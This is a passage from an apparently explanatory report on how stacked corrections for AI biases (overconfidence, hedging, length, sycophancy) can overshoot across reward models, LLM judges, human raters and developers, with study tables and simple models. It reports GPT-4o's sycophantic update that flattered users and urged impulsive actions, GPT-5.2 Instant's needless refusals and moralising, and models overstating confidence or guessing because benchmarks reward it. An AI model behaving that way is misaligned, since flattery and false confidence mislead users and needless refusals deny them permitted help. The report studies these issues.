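In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues labelled answers with low, medium or high confidence. They recorded whether a reward model ranked the correct answer first, and which label it preferred on that answer. A good reward model should prefer high confidence when it ranks the correct answer first and low confidence when it doesn't. The table gives the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness at increasing strengths of the correction, α.

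| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full strength more than doubled the correlation, but 1.5 times full strength eliminated it. The two models that began with the highest correlations did best at half strength, although Skywork-Llama-8B's improvement was too small to matter. Using Skywork-Qwen-8B's best setting on Skywork-Llama-8B would cut Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation by almost two thirds.

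The correction formula helps explain the drop. It leaves 1 − α of the original activation along each direction it targets, so α = 0.5 leaves half, α = 1 leaves nothing, and α = 1.5 leaves half with the sign reversed. Although α = 0.5 and α = 1.5 miss zero by the same amount, the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B is 0.33 at α = 0.5 and only 0.01 at α = 1.5, where the correction overshoots.

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the harm from an extra correction. If one team removed the whole component and another then subtracted half of it again, as measured in the original activations, the total would be α = 1.5. But Fein and colleagues varied a single correction at one stage. They did not change what a generator, rater or judge did, or train a generator on the results.

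### LLM judges and hedged answers

LLM judges can penalise hedging even when they are given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to GPT-4's answers, without changing whether the answers were right. The judges then marked them against a reference answer.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain / hedged (%) | Wrong answers rejected: plain / hedged (%) |
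|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 / 47.8 | 46.8 / 87.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 / 91.8 | 67.9 / 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 / 77.4 | 85.3 / 89.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 / 88.5 | 91.7 / 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 / 73.7 | 82.1 / 88.6 |

All the judges except GPT-4 Turbo treated a hedge as a sign of error. Some hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", sound like refusals, but they hardly affected people. Nine human raters who also had reference answers were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Raters without reference answers might rely more on tone.

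This penalty can discourage honesty about uncertainty. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when neither hedged, but 22.8% when the researchers added hedges only to its answers. A developer who trained a model to express doubt could easily mistake such a drop for a loss of quality.

Later judges vary widely in how easily an assertive tone sways them. In the test by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, the share of correct verdicts overturned ranged from 6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 68% for the specialised judge Prometheus-7B.

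Evaluation designers also push both toward and away from hedging. A rubric in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1 point out of 5 for a confident, entirely wrong answer, 2 for an equally wrong but unconfident one, and 3 for "I don't know". Most benchmarks reward guessing instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that if a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing always has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Among the popular evaluations it reviewed, only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

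Some prompts for detecting hedging don't distinguish useful caveats from empty ones. One in *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and any caveat that qualifies the position. That may be adequate for measuring how often models hedge, but a developer who used it to penalize hedging would discourage specific warnings as much as empty disclaimers.

### Training models to state their confidence

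The raw bias can be much larger than the 15 points in the earlier example. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that answered 16 to 29% of a set of ten-option questions correctly, and found that their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

Rewarding correct answers does nothing about this, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) explains, because a confident mistake and a hesitant one earn the same reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes *proper scoring rules*, which give the best expected score to a model that reports its true chance of being right. One of them, the Brier score, is (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is

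p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q = p. Training with this score acts as a residual correction, since it lowers confidence that is too high, raises confidence that is too low, and has no further effect once the two match. Two teams that both added a Brier score to the training loss would still be aiming at q = p.

A fixed penalty on confidence would move that target. Suppose an LLM judge penalizes confident answers by adding λq to the loss. The best report is then q = p − λ/2. With λ = 0.3, a model that is right 80% of the time learns to report 65%, and a second judge with the same penalty lowers that to 50%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that good calibration training doesn't protect a model from a fixed correction elsewhere in the reward.

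Calibration training can work well by itself. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it lowered Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence from 87% to 40% and narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy from 52 points to 4.5. It did this largely by lowering the model's confidence in wrong answers, rather than lowering confidence equally across all answers.

However, the result may not carry over to other settings. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that calibration under one prompt may not hold under another. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it. An engineer who measured overconfidence on answers presented as the model's own, then subtracted that amount from its confidence in user-supplied answers, would therefore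 subtract too much.

### Whether readers discount confidence that is already accurate

Readers don't always interpret a model's stated confidence as its developers intended. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) points out that even an accurate forecast can mislead because people disagree about what words such as "likely" mean. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) addresses this by choosing hedging phrases according to the average probabilities people attach to them.

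*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports that longer explanations also made users more confident in answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence brought users' estimates of accuracy closer to the truth. A developer who shortens a model's answers may therefore also lower readers' confidence in them, and could overcorrect by softening the wording as well.

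Readers who know that an AI is overconfident can overcorrect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants guessed which city a photo showed, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. In the first experiment, the adoption rate for its advice was 70% when the AI was overconfident, with stated confidence averaging 80%, and 57% when it was calibrated, with confidence averaging 70%. In the second, the researchers told participants beforehand whether the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback on ten practice questions. The adoption rate was 46% for the overconfident AI and 59% for the calibrated one. The overconfident AI's rate had gone from 13 points above the calibrated AI's to 13 points below it, although their advice was equally accurate.

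The warning may have been too strong, because its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. But a warning that the AI was underconfident didn't significantly increase adoption, so people may have lost trust in an AI whose stated confidence was inaccurate. People who knew about the overconfidence accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

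Those participants were discounting an AI that was still overconfident. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied how people respond after an AI stops being overconfident. People bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI's answers were right, and learned the result each time. After ten ordinary answers, one group saw five confident mistakes, then 45 answers whose confidence matched their accuracy. After the mistakes, this group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in a group that never saw them. In a follow-up with one to nine mistakes, bets hardly recovered, and the average after the fortieth answer was within 0.2 cents of the average before it.

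So readers can keep discounting a model's stated confidence after the discount is no longer warranted. This experiment doesn't show whether they would do so after a developer released a retrained model and announced the change, or when the model expressed doubt in words instead of numbers.

The learning model that Li and Steyvers fitted to their participants gives a rough idea of how large the leftover discount could be. It predicts the accuracy v that a person expects when the AI states confidence c:

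log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(c)

By the end, b averaged about −1.9 among people who had adapted to the overconfident AI. At a stated confidence of 50% the last term is zero, so they would expect the AI to be right only 13% of the time. The experiment's standard AI was right half the time at that confidence. If these people had then used the standard AI, they would at first have underestimated its accuracy on such answers by 37 percentage points. Li and Steyvers didn't test a switch, and feedback would presumably have reduced the error.

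### Corrections that cancel on average

Opposite errors can cancel out in an accuracy score. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports an experiment in which judges chose between a right and a wrong answer. Hedging both answers barely changed Llama-3-8B's accuracy, from 77.0% to 78.9%, but 22.1% of its verdicts switched, almost as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Some of those switches may be random variation or effects of rewriting the answers.

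Zhou and colleagues' tests show the same pattern. Across the 12 biases they tested, their changes turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 4,504 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. Its accuracy fell by only 2 points, although 15% of its verdicts changed.

A generator trained to hedge and a judge that penalises hedging could produce a similar result. The table below takes the rates at which Llama-3-8B accepts and rejects single answers and applies them to a hypothetical set in which half the answers are right. A perfect judge would accept 50%.

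| Answers the generator hedges | Answers accepted (%) | Verdicts that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 71 |
| A random half | 52 | 69 |
| All | 30 | 68 |
| Only the wrong ones | 54 | 91 |

When the generator hedges at random, the judge accepts almost exactly the right share of answers but gets nearly a third of its verdicts wrong. A team that looked only at the acceptance rate would think the two corrections had cancelled out. If the developer later removed the needless hedges, the acceptance rate would rise to 74% even though the answers were no more accurate and the judge was unchanged.

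The judge's penalty is useful in the last row because the hedges there mark real errors. But training on the judge's verdicts would undermine this. The judge accepts 53% of wrong answers when they are plain and only 13% when they are hedged, so the generator would score higher by leaving out the hedges.

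## Experiments that combine several corrections

In the experiments that apply more than one correction, a single team chooses all of them and usually applies them to one system. These experiments are a poor model of separate teams correcting without consulting each other, but they show how one correction can change the effect of another.

### Fairness corrections at successive stages

*Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) is an early example. It studied classifiers that make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone is a good credit risk. These classifiers can treat one group worse than another, and engineers can correct for that in the training data, in the way the classifier learns, or in its finished predictions. The paper tested nine such corrections alone and in 50 combinations of two or three, with at most one at each stage. It compared the results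 with an uncorrected classifier on four datasets, covering income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing.

All nine corrections address unfairness between a privileged and an unprivileged group, though they define it differently. Ghai and colleagues used the default settings throughout, even for the combinations. But each stage worked on the output of the one before, so some corrections could adjust for the effects of earlier ones.

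More corrections made the classifiers fairer on average, up to a point. The share of gaps between groups smaller than one percentage point rose from 2% with no correction to 12% with three. But three corrections beat two only half the time when Ghai and colleagues compared averages across all their fairness measures. On accuracy and F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms), three did worse than two 75% of the time.

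With two corrections, the gap in how often the privileged and unprivileged groups received a favourable prediction shrank from 12 points to 5. But as the number of corrections rose from zero to three, the F1 score fell from 69% to 61% for the privileged group and from 63% to 49% for the unprivileged one, which doubled the F1 gap from 6 points to 12. On the income data, 13 of the corrections and combinations narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the classifier wrongly predicted a low income for a high earner. Ten of the 13 also made this error more common for men, women or both.

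It is hard to tell how many combinations overshot, because most of the results are absolute values, which are the same whether a gap favours men or women. The results also depend heavily on the measure of fairness. One combination of three corrections ranked first of 60 on two measures and last on another.

### Two corrections for the same length bias

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, come closer to stacking, because they apply two corrections for length to the same scorer. The scorer is a *process reward model*, which rates each step of a mathematical solution rather than just the final answer. They found that such models gave higher scores to steps that someone had padded or simply repeated. Their corrected score for a step x is

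r*(x) = r(x)s(x) − c·s(x) − αℓ(x)

Here r is the original score, between 0 and 1, and ℓ is the length of the step in tokens. The last term is a fixed penalty of α per token. The other correction, s, is also between 0 and 1 and comes from a small model trained to detect length and wordiness. The coefficient c sets its strength. In the full version, Zheng and colleagues also train the scorer and the small model together to make the scorer's ratings uncorrelated with length.

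In a test, the scorer chose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Eight were original solutions by Llama-3-70B and eight were padded versions of them.

| Corrections | Correct solutions chosen (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 440 |
| Fixed penalty | 58.2 | 398 |
| Learned estimate | 58.2 | 414 |
| Both | 60.1 | 315 |
| Both, with joint training | 61.5 | 258 |

The two corrections shortened the chosen solutions by 43 and 26 tokens when applied alone, but by 126 when applied together. With solutions from two other models, the combined effect was again roughly twice the sum of the separate effects.

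The formula suggests a reason. For two steps with the same s, the corrected scores differ by s times the difference in r, minus α times the difference in length. If s is 0.5, the learned correction halves the difference in quality scores but leaves the fixed penalty at full size, so the penalty counts for twice as much relative to quality. This would happen to a team that chose α before someone else added the learned correction, even if the team never changed α.

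Zheng and colleagues avoided that problem by testing different values of α with the other corrections already in place. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions chosen, for solutions written by three models.

| Penalty per token (α) | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections at all | 57.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| 0.00001 | 60.6 | 48.1 | 44.9 |
| 0.0001 | 61.5 | 49.3 | 45.9 |
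| 0.001 | 60.6 | 47.9 | 44.4 |
| 0.01 | 56.8 | 40.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.1 | 53.7 | 35.3 | 32.6 |

The best penalty was 0.0001 for all three sets of solutions. At ten times that penalty, the scorer did slightly worse than the uncorrected one on two sets, and at a hundred times it did worse on all three. Accuracy fell even though the test doesn't penalize choosing an original over its padded copy. The correction therefore overshot in the sense of losing accuracy, but this doesn't prove that the length bias changed sign. Showing that would require checking whether the scorer now rated padded steps below equally good concise ones.

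The table also suggests that modest stacking would do little harm here. If a second team applied the same penalty again, α would be 0.0002, which lies between two rows that differ by at most 1.5 points.

Combining the two corrections without joint training helped some scorers more than others. On Llama-3-70B's solutions to a set of competition problems, four scorers gained between 0.8 and 4.0 points, and those that had chosen the longest solutions before correction gained the most. When EurusPRM chose among MetaMath-Mistral-7B's solutions, the corrections lowered its accuracy from 54.3% to 53.4%. Corrections that don't shrink enough when there is less bias to remove would be expected to cause such a drop, but differences this small could also be chance.

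### Why correcting different biases is not stacking

Suppose a scorer favours padding and flattery by 10 points each. One correction removes the padding bias and another removes the flattery bias, leaving both at zero. These corrections aren't stacked, because they adjust for different biases.

Corrections for different biases can still overshoot if they affect each other's targets. If each of two corrections also takes 3 points off the other bias, both biases end up at −3, even though each correction looks exactly right when tested alone on its own bias. With five biases and five corrections, each bias would end up at −12, a larger error than the original. These numbers are invented, but similar spillover occurred with the internal corrections that Fein and colleagues applied to reward models.

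Their method removes a direction from a model's activations h for each bias. If an engineer measured two directions p₁ and p₂ separately and subtracted both, the result would be

h′ = h − (p₁·h)p₁ − (p₂·h)p₂

The amount left along p₁ would then be −(p₁·p₂)(p₂·h). This is zero if the directions are perpendicular. If they are identical, it is the original amount with its sign reversed, as happens when two teams each subtract the whole bias. Fein and colleagues prevent this by first removing from p₂ the part that lies along p₁, a standard procedure (Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation), so that they subtract any overlap only once.

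In one experiment, researchers removed the directions for length, hedging, stated confidence and the position of an answer in a list from each reward model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, no more than when they removed the length direction alone. The largest drop was 1.9 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The combination therefore did little harm to the models' general judgment, but overall accuracy doesn't measure whether each bias ended up closer to zero.

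The combination also changed the scale of the rewards. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the length, hedging and position directions cut the average gap between good and bad answers from 10.7 points to 5.5. If another team then subtracted a fixed length penalty, the penalty would be about twice as large relative to that gap. Corrections for position and hedging can therefore strengthen a later correction for length.

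Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, measured how much corrections for different biases overlap in generators answering multiple-choice questions. They studied seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's wrong suggestion, an irrelevant fact and a fake earlier answer by the model itself. For each cue, they found the direction in the model's representations that separated cases where the model gave in from cases where it held firm, then subtracted it.

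In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting a cue's own direction repaired 29.2% of the errors that cue had caused. Subtracting a different cue's direction repaired 21.9%, and subtracting a random direction repaired 0.8%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%. In both models, a correction designed for a different bias was about three quarters as effective as the one designed for the bias being corrected. Gupta and colleagues chose the correction strengths to repair as many errors as possible, without requiring the model to keep its correct answers, so a weaker correction might affect other biases less. They also didn't subtract two directions together, which would have shown whether the overlap leads to overshoot.

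The overlap between two biases' directions is hard to predict from how similar the biases look. A user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer both anchor the model to a particular option, but the cosine between their directions was −0.25 in Llama, meaning they pointed partly opposite ways, and +0.40 in Gemma-2-9B.

### Combining changes to an LLM judge

Soumik compared nine ways of running an LLM judge, including the plain prompt, on five judges released in 2024 and 2025. Agreement with people rose most when the judge reasoned step by step, used a rubric and ran a second time with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie. Swapping the order targets a preference for whichever answer comes first, while the reasoning and the rubric are meant to improve judgment in general. None of the three has an adjustable strength, so Soumik could not tune them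 separately or together.

The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label. MT-Bench contains ordinary pairs of answers, while LLMBar contains adversarial pairs, in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

| Judge | MT-Bench: plain / combined | LLMBar: plain / swap only / reasoning only / combined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 69.5 | 74.0 / 70.0 / 87.0 / 78.0 |
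| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 65.7 | 73.4 / 62.3 / 76.4 / 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 71.0 | 80.0 / 78.5 / 83.0 / 81.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 65.5 | 83.5 / 76.0 / 83.5 / 76.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 / 69.5 | 66.5 / 60.0 / 70.5 / 53.5 |

On MT-Bench, the combination raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama, and made almost no difference for the other two judges. On LLMBar, it did worse than reasoning alone for every judge, and Llama scored 13 points lower than with the plain prompt.

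Much of the harm probably comes from the swap. Used alone, it lowered agreement on LLMBar for all five judges, and the drops for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama are too large to be explained by chance. There was little bias for it to correct, since none of the judges showed more than a slight preference for either position when given two identical answers. The swap mainly produced ties. On MT-Bench, it raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21%, which can improve agreement because people called 24% of those pairs ties. But on LLMBar, a tie is always wrong because one answer is always better.

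The combination could also undo the benefit of one of its parts. Claude preferred content with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing Markdown, it scored 0.68 with the plain prompt. Reasoning alone lowered the score to 0.49, but all three changes together raised it to 0.73. The combination also shifted four of the five judges towards longer answers. Soumik didn't test every subset of the three changes, so it isn't clear which ones caused these shifts.

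A developer who checked only Claude's agreement on MT-Bench would see a large improvement and might miss its remaining preference for formatting. With the plain prompt, Claude had slightly preferred shorter answers, so a length correction based on that prompt would strengthen its new preference for longer ones.

### Varying the generator and the evaluator together

No experiment appears to have varied the corrections to a generator and its evaluator together, let alone to a generator, human raters and an LLM judge, though the literature is large and one may have been missed. The prediction that such corrections add up across parties therefore rests on derivations and on experiments that varied the corrections to one party at a time.

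Zheng and colleagues ran the closest experiment on length. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematical model, using rewards from a process reward model, once with their length correction and once without. With the correction, the model gave more correct answers and shorter solutions. But both runs started from the same model. To test whether corrections combine to overcorrect, they would also have needed to start from a version its developer had already trained to be brief, and check whether training with the corrected reward then removed steps the model needed.

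For confidence, the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues comes closest to combining several corrections, because people kept discounting the simulated AI's confidence after it had become accurate. But seeing its mistakes had taught them to do so, and no second evaluator then scored the answers.

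## What happens when each party keeps adjusting to the others

The calculations so far assume that each party corrects once and then stops. In practice, developers retrain their models and other teams rewrite rating guidelines and judge prompts, often in response to the same complaint. Suppose users object that the one-line answer about frozen rice leaves out the bacteria. The developer, the guideline writer and the judge's designer all ask for more detail, and the next version adds so many storage tips and disclaimers that the answer is hard to find. All three then have a reason to ask for shorter answers again.

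A simple model shows when such swings die out. Let x be the net bias that a public test reveals. Each of k parties reads the result, keeps its earlier corrections, and removes a further share g of x before anyone runs the test again. The next value is

(1 − kg)x

The table applies this to three parties and a starting bias of 15 points. In the last column, the parties take turns instead, and each measures the bias again before correcting it. The numbers are invented.

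| Round | All at once, g = 1 | All at once, g = 0.5 | All at once, g = 0.2 | In turn, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | −30 | −7.5 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 60 | 3.75 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −120 | −1.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

If each of the three parties subtracts the full overconfidence it observes, 15 points of overconfidence become 30 points of underconfidence. Each party then raises confidence by 30 points, which produces 60 points of overconfidence. On a real confidence scale, these swings would soon reach the ends of the scale.

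If k parties each correct a share g of the current bias in every round, the bias settles at zero only if kg is between 0 and 2, and it avoids changing sign only if kg is at most 1. With three parties, each share must be below two thirds for the bias to settle and at most one third to keep it from changing sign. With ten parties, the limits are one fifth and one tenth. A team that doesn't know how many others are correcting for the bias can't tell whether its own share is small enough.

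Parties that take turns adjusting don't have this problem. The bias then shrinks for any g between 0 and 2, however many parties there are, as the earlier formula for residual corrections shows.

### When honesty looks like weakness

In this model nobody anticipates what the others will do. Economists have studied what happens when people do anticipate each other, usually using examples such as financial analysts who want investors to think well of a stock. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, analysed a sender who knows the true value of something and wants the audience to believe it is higher. Some of the audience take the message literally, while the rest know how much the sender exaggerates and subtract exactly that amount.

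For example, an analyst knows that a share is worth x dollars and wants investors to value it at x + b on average. If a fraction a of investors are credulous, the analyst's published figure m has to satisfy

am + (1 − a)x = x + b

which gives m = x + b/a. Say the share is worth $80, the analyst wants an average of $85, and a quarter of investors are credulous. The analyst publishes $100. Credulous investors believe it, the others subtract $20 and arrive at $80, and the average is $85. If half the investors were credulous, $90 would be enough. So the more people discount, the more the analyst exaggerates.

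The discount is right as long as the exaggeration continues. If the analyst publishes the true $80, the credulous investors believe it, but the others still subtract $20 and arrive at $60. The average estimate drops to $65, so the analyst has good reason to exaggerate again.

A developer who fixes an overconfident model could be in the same position. If users and judges take 15 points off every model's stated confidence, the one accurate model looks worse than it is next to its rivals, at least until people notice the change. Overconfidence can then persist without any intent to deceive on the model's part, if the developer simply keeps whichever version scores better. Applying the argument to AI models is conjecture, and confidence, unlike a share price, has a maximum. Kartik and colleagues note that when a scale has a maximum, there is an equilibrium in which messages reveal the truth only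 up to some threshold below it. If models overstated their confidence by 20 points, answers with an 80% and a 95% chance of being right would both be stated at 100%, and users and judges couldn't tell them apart by applying a discount.

### Advisers who know that listeners have been warned

People exaggerate more when they expect others to discount what they say, or at least when they know their audience has been warned. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested what happens when advisers must disclose a conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail. In it, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value for each. Estimators read a suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, and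 made their own estimate.

Estimators in every group earned more for being accurate. Some advisers were paid for the accuracy of the estimator's estimate, and others for how far it exceeded the true value, which gave them a conflict of interest. In one group with this conflict, a note under the adviser's suggestion told the estimator about it. The table gives averages in dollars.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
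|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimate | 3.61 | 5.17 | 7.64 |
| Estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00, but it widened the gap between suggestion and estimate by only $2.47, which could be due to chance. The warned estimators made larger errors than the unwarned ones and appear to have earned less, though the difference in pay narrowly missed statistical significance. Telling everyone the true values in the last three rounds didn't noticeably help.

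The warned estimators' average guess almost exactly matched the jars' average value of $18.16, even though their individual guesses had become less accurate. Students generally undervalued the jars, and the inflated advice happened to pull the average back up. Someone who checked only the average would have wrongly concluded that disclosure worked perfectly.

Because of the undervaluing, discounting the advice could also make an estimate less accurate. A follow-up with 261 people avoided this by using local house prices, which participants judged more accurately, and by keeping the same adviser and estimator together for four rounds. This time, disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. But advisers with a conflict of interest again exaggerated most when they had to disclose it.

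Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. The coin experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first has an obvious counterpart in how a company trains a model.

The coin estimators discounted too little, whereas the people warned about an overconfident AI in the city-photo experiment discounted too much. One difference is that the advisers' suggestions rose in response to the warning, while the simulated AI's confidence was fixed. So whether a warning leads to overcorrection may depend partly on whether the other side can react to it.

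### Corrections that outlast the bias

A correction can also become too large when the bias shrinks but the correction doesn't. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026.

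| Status in September 2026 | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Abandoning correct answers when challenged; inventing citations |
| Weakened | 17 | Judges' preference for longer answers; susceptibility to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 | Judges' preference for their own output; praise that follows the user's preference; uneven random numbers |

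The expired effects lasted an average of about 16 months after publication, according to *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian news report on the study. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within about six weeks of the paper describing the problem, while a stereotype of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

Suppose a rater learned from an old paper that models overstate their confidence by 15 points, and the effect has since fallen to a fifth of that, or 3 points. If the rater still subtracts 15, the net bias is −12 points. This is true whether developers corrected the habit deliberately or it faded as models became more capable, and the study's trends aren't enough to tell which happened. A finding that no longer holds for models in general can still be true of individual models, so dropping every old correction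 would also be a mistake.

A general warning about sycophancy can be both out of date and too weak. Newer models have mostly stopped abandoning correct answers when users challenge them, but their praise follows the user's preferences more than before. A rater who has learned to distrust "You're right" is watching for the older problem. The same warning may not help the rater notice when a model calls a mediocre poem wonderful because its author likes it.

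The models' preference for abstracts written by AI reversed in the fitted trend, so newer models favour human-written ones. A team that still gives human abstracts a bonus to offset the old preference would be adding to the new one. Queen and Zou didn't establish why the preference reversed, and overcorrection by developers is only one possibility.

The measurements in published research are usually old. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications comparing language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. In 2026, about 69% of the publications covered models at least a year old. Turner (2026) says in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that months of peer review would probably have made even the Stanford results out of date.

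Delay makes a cycle possible with just one party. Suppose a developer removes a share g of the bias each round, but the available measurement is one round old:

next bias = current bias − g × previous bias

With g = 1 and a bias of 15 points in the first two rounds, the bias goes 15, 15, 0, −15, −15, 0 and then repeats. When it reaches zero, the developer is still reacting to the earlier 15 and pushes it below zero. If g is less than 1, the bias shrinks towards zero over time, but it changes sign at least once unless g is a quarter or less. When several parties react together, these limits apply to their combined share, kg.

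How quickly a correction goes out of date depends on the habit it corrects. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on its generation, while how it does so depends on the company that built it. A warning that "language models give in to users" may therefore be accurate for one generation but not the next.

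### A new judge for the same answers

Automated judges change too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compared eight LLM judges on fixed sets of answers, so any change in the results had to come from the judging. On LLMBar, the set of deliberately tricky pairs, the smallest Qwen3 judge was 46% accurate and the largest was 68% accurate. Successive releases of the MiniMax judges showed no reliable difference in accuracy.

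The judges also differed in verbosity bias. When the researchers added harmless padding to answers, the measured bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. A fixed length correction sized for that Qwen3 judge would be roughly four times too large for a MiniMax one. After a switch from the Qwen3 judge to a MiniMax one, a developer watching the generator's score might conclude that its answers had become too long, even if the generator hadn't changed.

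A newer version of a judge can be more lenient than the one it replaces, although teams often assume it will be stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions from three model families score the same machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on proposals chosen as reference points, but on the wider set the difference was small and could have been zero.

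Suppose a team expects the new Qwen judge to be stricter by 0.3 standard deviations and raises all its scores by that much. The judge is actually 0.33 more lenient, so the scores end up 0.63 too high compared with the old ones, almost twice the shift without the correction.

In other cases, adjusting every score by a constant would not help. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and replacing version 3.1 with it changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. It still wrote specific comments about each proposal and, when asked to list defects without giving a score, found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores, and the same version didn't have the problem on code reviews. A team that noticed only its higher average might lower every score, which would leave most of the proposals tied.

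### Changes to ChatGPT's tone

OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT look at first like the swings in the model. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

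In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) specifies that immediate thumbs-up ratings had too much influence. This explanation describes a stronger push towards pleasing users and gives no sign that OpenAI had been trying to correct a model that was too blunt.

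By early 2026, users were instead complaining that GPT-5.2 Instant refused questions it could have answered safely and sounded overcautious or preachy, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published on 3 March. Its tone could also seem "cringe", with unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. OpenAI intended the new model to refuse less often and use fewer caveats, moralising preambles and phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

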